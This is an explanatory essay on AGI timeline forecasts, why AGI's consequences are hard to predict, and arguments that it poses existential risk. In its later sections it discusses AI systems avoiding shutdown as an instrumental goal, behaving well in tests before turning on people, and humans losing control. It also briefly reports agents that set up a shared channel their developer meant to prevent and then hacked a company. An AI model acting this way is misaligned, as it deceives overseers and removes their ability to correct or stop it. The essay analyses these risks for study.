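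### Why the dates are decades apart

This is partly because some definitions are stricter than others. No human could meet the institute's definition, because nobody is in the top tenth of lawyers, accountants and programmers at once. A panellist could therefore accept that present models match an ordinary adult and still forecast AGI for 2050.

The term "high-level machine intelligence" has also changed meaning. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined it as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their respondents gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts' first survey got a later date, but its definition was much harder to meet, so the difference doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic.

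The forecasting site Metaculus runs two questions on general AI that also differ in difficulty. The easier one requires a single system to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the math section of an American college-entrance exam, and learn an old Atari game. The harder one requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, score highly on benchmarks of knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car. A forecaster who expects slow progress in robotics could reasonably give dates many years apart for the two questions.

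Strictness can't explain everything, though. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and wording may contribute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the gap in the 2023 round at more than 69 years, so it isn't limited to one survey. This suggests that many respondents don't have a settled view and form one in response to the question.

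The analysts' choices matter as well. Each respondent to AI Impacts gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that someone must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. One way is to average them:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

where Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the machines arrive by year t. The headline date is the year when F(t) reaches 0.5. Suppose that three researchers reach even odds in 2030, 2060 and 2100, and that their probabilities for 2045 are 0.95, 0.35 and 0.20. The average for 2045 is 0.5, so the headline date is 2045, fifteen years before the middle researcher's own date.

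The institute's 2050 is easy to misread for another reason, because it is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The unconditional probability is

P(AGI by year t) = 0.8 × P(AGI by year t | AGI before 2100).

This gives only 40 per cent by 2050. The odds become even when the second factor reaches 0.625, around 2057 if we draw a straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from two questions, but it puts even odds about seven years later than the date people usually quote.

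Finally, the survey answers are older than their publication dates suggest. AI Impacts published its results in September 2026, but researchers had answered 21 months earlier, before GPT-5 and Astra. The institute's panel answered about four months before Astra and the Navier–Stokes proof.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Several groups of forecasters have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament. Superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3 per cent, and domain experts 8.6 per cent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The tournament had 172 questions, so a few unlikely things were bound to happen, but later misses were also underestimates.

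In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Clay Institute's seven. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) puts the number of survey respondents at 2,778, and VentureBeat reports the forecast as 27 years. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs came about three years after the survey.

Even a panel surveyed in August and September 2025, after the olympiad result, expected to wait much longer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven problems by 2040. The survey had 277 expert participants, 63 of them computer scientists (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The Riemann proof meets the forecast's condition despite Levent Alpöge's part in it,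 because substantial help counts. It came little more than a year into the fifteen years the forecast allowed, though that doesn't make a 60 per cent forecast wrong.

Forecasters have probably underestimated the pace of AI progress on software too. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked what time horizon AI would reach on software tasks by the end of the year, at 80 per cent reliability. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

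Other forecasters did better in a survey about what AI would achieve in 2025. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that they underestimated the industry's revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Half of them expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks gives only limited support to that date, because predicting next year's scores is much easier than predicting AGI. They were also mostly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community, so they may have been right about 2025 because they expect fast progress every year.

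### The changes of mind in November 2026

The most important recent revisions followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff. They estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

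This surprised people who study the subject professionally. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, revised its forecast dates within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human team and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given this only a 50 per cent chance before 2029.

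Such a date depends on further acceleration, because doubling the pace only brings something ten years away to five years away. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) describes one of the group's methods for projecting this acceleration in coding. The forecasters estimate how many times faster AI makes software engineers, subtract 1, and assume that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate. A speed-up of 1.5 times then becomes 2 times after one doubling, 3 after two and 5 after three. Small errors in the starting point or the rate can therefore change the forecast date substantially.

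In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development in 2027. By the end of 2025 progress seemed slower, and the group's revised model put superintelligence in 2034, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* (2026) reported. Less than a year later the group had returned to 2027. It is reasonable to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but such large swings suggest that the latest date isn't very stable either.

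There are also good reasons for caution about METR's evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in the response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

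The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the fast forecasts are wrong. He argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, while real research is messy. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal data show that its AI's time horizon on real tasks, at 80 per cent reliability, grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they examined. But the acceleration will be harder to sustain if AI still struggles with long, real research tasks.

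In a Defense One article of 19 November headlined *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. The AI Futures Project argues the same. These reasons don't address critics' objection that language models can't be generally intelligent at all. Three days later, Yann LeCun, one of these critics, was still mocking the idea that superintelligence had arrived.

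### How much weight the forecasts deserve

To the extent that researchers and forecasters agree, they judge that AGI is possible, will probably arrive this century, and isn't here yet under a demanding definition. Serious forecasters disagree by decades about the date, and the disagreement is partly related to where people work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' success. AI Impacts' survey probably includes too few company researchers, because their companies now publish less, so its dates may be later than a balanced sample would give.

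80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of forecaster and finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years, though none looks especially reliable. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now, so a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that forecasters have been adjusting too slowly. This is a reason to expect AGI somewhat sooner than the surveys' medians, but it doesn't justify accepting 2027. The forecasts were most clearly wrong about mathematics and software, where AI can check its work quickly, and the definitions of AGI with the latest dates cover much more than those two fields.

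Nobody seems to have published a survey of researchers taken since the Riemann proof. Shane Legg's higher estimate of late November is one person's view. A new survey would probably give earlier dates. It would be less useful for judging whether AGI has already arrived, because that depends so much on the definition.

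## Why the consequences of AGI are hard to foresee

Even if forecasters agreed on a date for AGI, they wouldn't know what would happen next. There are at least five reasons for this, and more research could help with some much more than others.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

Suppose a club chess player tries to predict each move of a modern chess program and is right 60 per cent of the time. Her chance of predicting every move in a 40-move game is 0.6^40, or about one in 750 million. But if she played against the program, she could be nearly certain of losing.

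Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who knew exactly where IBM's Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. A club player therefore can't get much better at guessing its moves and remain a club player. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, who wrote of a "technological singularity". The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls our state of mind when we consider such a capable program Vingean uncertainty. *Vingean uncertainty* explains that as a program becomes more capable, we become less confident of its exact actions and more confident of their final outcome.

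That confidence in the outcome depends on knowing the program's aim. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win because they had built it to. Developers of frontier models are much less sure what their systems will pursue. If a system's alignment is in doubt, we can predict only that it will probably get whatever it pursues. Even that prediction fails if several equally capable systems pursue conflicting aims.

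The range of possible surprises also depends on where a system can act. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and knock over the board. An AI that can only send proofs to a proof checker is similarly limited, however strange its proofs are. An agent with internet access and a budget can act in far more ways. Developers have some control over this uncertainty because they decide what to connect a system to.

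### What to compare AGI with

People often estimate the effects of something new from a reference class of similar past cases. Nobody agrees on which past cases AGI resembles.

If AGI is one more technology, the record is reassuring. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace says that if something has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it will happen next time is

P = (s + 1) / (n + 2).

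Suppose we list 100 important technologies, from the printing press to the nuclear reactor. None has caused human extinction, so Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1/102 chance of doing so, or just under 1 per cent. With a list of 1,000, the chance is about 0.1 per cent, and history doesn't determine how long the list should be. The list also could never include a technology that had killed everyone, because nobody would be left to count it.

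AGI can also be compared to a change in the whole economy or culture. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says that if AI speeds up its own development as much as some people expect, the consequences could be comparable in scale to those of the Enlightenment. The Industrial Revolution, another candidate, eventually made people much richer and longer-lived, but it also armed empires and began to warm the climate, which hardly anyone in 1780 could have foreseen. This comparison suggests that AGI will bring enormous changes that people survive. But it is a single case. After one trial without an extinction, Laplace's rule would give a one-third probability of extinction in the next, and that figure mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption.

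The comparison with a more capable species is much more alarming. About 60,000 years ago, at least three other kinds of human were alive, including the Neanderthals. All of them disappeared as *Homo sapiens* spread, though scientists dispute how far our ancestors were to blame. If we count three extinctions in three cases, Laplace's rule gives an 80 per cent chance of extinction in the next case. But fewer than 2 per cent of mammal species have died out since 1500, even though they also lived alongside a more capable species, humans. Close competitors probably fare worst, and we don't know whether AGI would compete with people for the same things. People will also design AGI, whereas the Neanderthals had no control over what *Homo sapiens* was like.

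In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the picture of a single superior mind and argue that every earlier explosion of intelligence in human history was social, and that the next will be too. If so, the invention of writing may be a better precedent than the extinction of the Neanderthals. The choice of reference class can therefore move the estimate from 0.1 to 80 per cent without any evidence about AI systems themselves.

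### Abilities that nobody forecast

One of the more predictable properties of a new model is its *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has improved over time and proposed using the measure to help pace AI development. But developers can't tell from perplexity which tasks a model will be able to do.

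The consequences of AGI are hard to foresee partly because steady improvement can look sudden. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the task about three times in 100,000 attempts. If the next model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it will succeed in 37 per cent of attempts, and if the one after that reaches 99.9 per cent, it will succeed in 90 per cent. Testers would see no sign of the ability in the first model and a reliable ability in the third. They could forecast this if they knew the steps and the error rates, but for most real tasks they don't.

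The forecasts that put AI's mathematical results decades too late are among the most clearly wrong. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta traces his own realisation to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began solving the hardest problems in a well-known American school competition. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. Hundreds of studies rely on the hypothesis. Ryan Williams of MIT had long doubted it and felt vindicated. Russell Impagliazzo, who had helped propose it, was less cheerful and told AFP, in an interview that The Standard published, "I have no idea what research will be like next year."

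People who forecast AI full-time have been surprised too. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group said its forecasts had barely changed. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues called the size of the acceleration "very unexpected" and calculated that it was five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario.

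### When self-improvement fades and when it runs away

Recursive self-improvement makes the consequences of AGI harder to foresee because it could change the pace of progress. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, described the idea in 1965. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes his argument. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

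But his conclusion doesn't follow. The argument may show that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better, or how long the work will take. If every improvement is harder to find than the last, progress can slow even as the designers become more capable.

Cunningham and colleagues show when this happens. Let A be *algorithmic efficiency*, so that doubling A halves the computing power that developers need to train a model of a given ability. If the human staff and the supply of computers stay fixed, a simple version of their model is

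dA/dt = k × A^ε,

where dA/dt is the speed at which A grows, k is a constant, and ε measures how strongly past progress helps further progress. In this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−ε) times as long as the one before. If ε is 0.5, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the last, and growth gradually fades. If ε is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If ε is 1.5, each takes 29 per cent less time, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into about three and a half years. Nothing real can double infinitely often, so the equation would stop being accurate at some point before then, but it doesn't tell us when.

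ε is the sum of two effects. The first is that existing discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this effect alone is well below 1. The second is that better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps people find still better algorithms. Good's intelligence explosion happens only if the second effect is strong enough to bring the total above 1.

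### Two papers from September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of this effect's strength. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. The feedback was therefore about three-fifths as strong as it needed to be, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

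Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, are more alarmed. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They focus on what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. Progress would then accelerate if the return to research effort, r, were above 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

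The two papers are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback while people still do much of the work, and Chan and colleagues agree that it hasn't yet reached the threshold. The larger uncertainty is whether something else would limit progress. New ideas have to be tested, and the limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, though nobody knows whether they do. Some parts of research may also resist automation. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part no longer needed any computing power, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues use "growth spurt" for a burst of progress that ends this way.

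Time may be another limit, since a large training run can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time each feedback cycle takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. A company with a fixed three-month cycle completes only four cycles a year, however capable its AI. A fixed cycle therefore rules out an intelligence explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it, with abilities becoming infinite in a finite time. Chan and colleagues' version, in which years of progress happen within months, would still be possible, because four very large steps could be enough.

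### Measurements inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published more about this feedback than most companies. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's figures, the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind those figures. A larger share also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, because AI might be taking over work that wasn't causing delays.

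In its risk report that August, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. METR, which had access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

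METR also found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but this estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. However, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

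Anthropic employees who used its best internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is hard to reconcile with progress only doubling. If the employees were right, something other than their working time, such as computing power for experiments, must have limited progress. Yet METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. In May 2026 METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and warned that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

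Sceptics have evidence of their own. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each further gain requires more research spending. In September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that there was no sign yet of acceleration. That was a reasonable reading of the public evidence because, as Mowshowitz notes, much of the speed-up appears only when the analysis includes unreleased models.

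Wang argues that AI will soon be able to automate all AI research, since such research is less intellectually demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis. But he also lists experimentation among the things AI still lacks, and experimentation may be the difficult part, since testing a new way of training a large model may take months.

Even with perfect measurements of speed, we couldn't tell whether progress had become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the idea of a reproduction number from epidemiology. Put simply, if each improvement leads to another 0.95 times as large, the effect dies out, but if the next is 1.05 times as large, it compounds. After three rounds, an improvement of size 1 has become 0.86 in the first case and 1.16 in the second, a difference too small to detect with measurements as rough as METR's. Self-amplifying progress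 could therefore begin before anyone noticed an acceleration, and progress could also be rapid without being self-amplifying.

### How people and other AI systems will respond

The consequences of AGI also depend on decisions people haven't made yet. The Indian Express reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes no deliberate slowdown.

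Forecasts can also change what happens. An alarming forecast may lead to regulation that prevents the predicted outcome, or cause a rival to speed up AI development. Chan and colleagues warn that a country might attack first, or threaten to, if it expected a competitor to gain a decisive military advantage. Countries could respond by cooperating or by going to war, and knowing more about how AI works wouldn't let us predict which.

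The same ability can be harmless or disastrous depending on whether the defences are ready, so the order in which abilities arrive matters a great deal. In computer security, AI can speed up both attack and defence. In biology, it might help design both a virus and a vaccine, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, predicts that AI that can replace human researchers will compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. Institutions that normally deal with new problems one after another would then face many at once.

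AI systems will also respond to one another. A group of 1,200 agents contains about 719,000 possible pairs and many more larger groups. Testing each agent alone reveals little about what they will do together. In July 2026, agents set up a shared message board, even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and then hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Clark reports in *Import AI 473* that the research organisation RAND has concluded that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open, because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown. This is sensible, although some options, such as stopping a system after it has spread, may not stay open for long.

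### What more research could settle

New data would help most on recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on spending to run AI systems as researchers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports. But Anthropic's redactions in METR's report show that some information is withheld deliberately, and publishing it could help other developers go faster.

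Better tests can find abilities sooner after training, though testers will still miss the ones they don't think to look for. Alignment research could make it easier to predict the outcome of a system's actions by showing what it pursues, but people would have to match the system's ability to predict its every action. Historians may find out why the Neanderthals disappeared, but even a complete account of the past wouldn't show which part of it AGI resembles.

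Simulated crises and experiments with many agents might reveal common patterns in how people and AI systems respond, but they can't show what a particular president will decide. There may also be a physical limit to prediction, which would apply even to a superintelligence. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

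Human history may be less chaotic than pinball, and even in pinball some things are predictable. Nobody can foresee the ball's path, but without a player it will end up at the bottom of the table.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time to learn

If AI spreads slowly enough, people may not have to foresee its consequences. They can watch the early effects and correct their mistakes, which is what people who regard AI as a normal technology expect to happen. Chan and colleagues acknowledge several reasons to think this is possible. AI may become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it does so generally. Even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for experiments, build up supplies of special materials and comply with regulations. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could improve very quickly at optimising algorithms without improving as quickly at other economically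 valuable work.

But however slowly customers adopt AI, a company can put an improved model to work on its own AI research almost immediately, without a product launch or outside approval. According to The Indian Express, the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic came from unreleased models. The public can't learn from a model's effects before it has seen the model.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The gradual view may still be right despite his change of mind, but slow adoption is more likely to leave time to learn about effects on jobs or schools, which appear as people use AI, than about dangers that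 begin inside the companies developing it.

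## The case that unknown consequences amount to an existential risk

Uncertainty about the consequences of AGI is a reason to expect danger only when combined with a further premise. Four arguments each provide one, based on the goals an AI might have, the source of human power, the fallibility of safety claims, and the fact that nobody can learn from an extinction.

### Few goals leave room for people

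The best-known argument rests on two claims that Bostrom (2012) defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and by "final goal" he means something an agent pursues for its own sake. A system could be far more intelligent than any human and care only about calculating the digits of pi.

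Bostrom supports this thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every fact about human suffering and still not care about it. Even if Hume was wrong and some moral truths would motivate any fully rational being, a system might plan superbly but lack the ability to grasp them. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that strongly wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

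The *instrumental convergence thesis* says that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different aims will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five, and the pi machine has a reason to adopt each:

- Self-preservation: it will calculate more digits if it is still running.
- Keeping its goal: a future version of itself that preferred chess would calculate fewer.
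- Becoming more intelligent: it might find faster methods.
- Better technology: it could build faster computers.
- More resources: it could run more of them.

Yann LeCun has objected that machines won't want to survive unless somebody programs them to. But the pi machine avoids shutdown without any wish to survive, because being shut down would stop it from doing its task.

A modest goal isn't obviously safer than an ambitious one. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each new check makes it barely more certain, but if the agent loses nothing by using more resources and has no better use for them, it will keep acquiring them and checking.

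The full argument runs:

1. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal.
2. Most final goals would give it a reason to acquire resources and remove threats.
3. People occupy resources that it could use, and might try to switch it off.
4. Only a small share of possible goals require keeping people alive and free.
5. We can't tell which goal it will have.
6. So it will probably have a goal that leads it to kill or disempower us.

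The first three premises come from Bostrom's paper, but the conclusion goes further than he did in 2012. He warned only that we can't assume a superintelligence would share human values or leave people alone, and thought that a machine devoted to calculating pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. He also gave a reason the fifth premise could be false, which is that we can predict a system will pursue a stable goal if competent designers manage to give it one. He noted that an agent may not benefit from expanding if it faces equally powerful rivals or if resources are hard to acquire.

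The argument reaches its conclusion by treating the choice of goal as something like a random draw. If one possible goal in a thousand were safe, a random draw would be disastrous 999 times in 1,000. Developers don't draw at random, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) that present methods give developers far too little control over a model's goals. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the model behaves well, rather than writing a goal into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training.

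Yudkowsky and Soares draw an analogy with natural selection, which gave our ancestors a taste for sweetness because sweet foods contained energy. People later invented sweeteners that contain almost none. In the same way, a model could acquire a goal that matches its developers' wishes in familiar conditions but departs from them in new ones. They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques would kill everyone.

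Good behaviour in tests would do little to reassure people who hold this view because, as Bostrom explains, an agent might cooperate for as long as this served its goal, then turn on people when it expected to do better without them. This makes the argument hard to rebut with evidence from weaker systems, which is uncomfortable even if the argument is right.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not know exactly what goal a system would have or how it would pursue it, but they are very confident about the outcome, much as a club player facing a chess program cannot predict its moves but expects to lose.

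### The position of the gorillas

The argument from control does not depend on how many goals are safe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls its central concern the *gorilla problem* in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage. Gorillas now survive only where people let them. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

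1. Humans control their own future, and that of other species, mainly because of their intelligence.
2. AGI will probably lead to machines that are much more intelligent than humans.
3. Nobody knows a reliable way for a less intelligent party to keep control of a more intelligent one.
4. So building such machines puts human control of the future at stake.

Alan Turing reached a similar conclusion in 1951, when he suggested that once machines could think, we should at some stage expect them to take control. Toby Ord develops the argument in *The Precipice*. He writes that if people created an AI that surpassed them in almost every field, humans would no longer be the most intelligent beings on Earth. Without a very good plan for keeping control, he thinks, they should expect to lose their place as the most powerful too.

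This conclusion is weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares's. Humanity's position would depend on what the machines did, but they might not do anything terrible. However, the conclusion doesn't depend on the machines being hostile. Most people wish gorillas well, and those who cleared their forests for farms and mines mostly had nothing against them. The loss of control could also be permanent, and so existential, because humans would have to win it back from more capable machines.

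The first premise is a little too simple. A lone human in a forest isn't more powerful than a gorilla. People became powerful by cooperating in large numbers and building on what earlier generations had learned. This doesn't offer much reassurance, though, since AI systems are easy to copy and start with much of humanity's written knowledge.

The third premise is the one we know least about. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that he knew of very few cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He gave the example of a baby and its mother, and added that evolution had put a lot of work into making that possible. There are arguably other cases, since voters and shareholders direct people cleverer than themselves through laws, elections and pay. But everyone involved in those arrangements is human, and the cleverest of them can't outthink all the rest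 together. These examples show that the less intelligent side can sometimes keep control, but not how large the gap in intelligence can get before it loses control.

### When the reassurance may be wrong

Suppose that experts study a dangerous technology and put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this isn't yet the probability of catastrophe. It is the probability of catastrophe *if the experts' argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

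P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the experts' argument is 90 per cent likely to be sound, and the risk is 5 per cent if it isn't. The possibility that it is sound adds 0.9 × 0.000001, or 0.0000009, to the overall risk, and the possibility that it isn't adds 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. The total is about 0.5 per cent, roughly 5,000 times the experts' figure of one in a million, and more than 99.9 per cent of it comes from the chance that they made a mistake.

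As an argument about danger, this becomes:

1. A very low estimate of risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound.
2. Careful arguments are unsound much more often than one time in a million.
3. If this one is unsound, the risk may be far higher than the estimate.
4. So the risk is probably higher than the estimate, perhaps by a very large factor.

Ord and colleagues have good evidence for the second premise. They cite a statistical model suggesting that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations, even though they know that a mistake could kill. Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers' model had left out a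 reaction involving one form of lithium.

The paper distinguishes three sources of error. The calculations may be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars probe because software mixed imperial and metric units. The model may leave something out, as it did at Castle Bravo. Or the theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within. Experts can check for the first two kinds of error by working more carefully, but Kelvin could not have found his mistake that way.

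Particle colliders are their main example. Before physicists at Brookhaven in New York switched on a new collider, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more of itself. One safety analysis, which took about 30 steps, put the probability of this below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk that the analysis reported.

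The argument that the collider was safe did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. But people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this and corrected for it. Their new estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion per year. So a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the danger is real, and correcting it can even leave the estimated risk lower than before.

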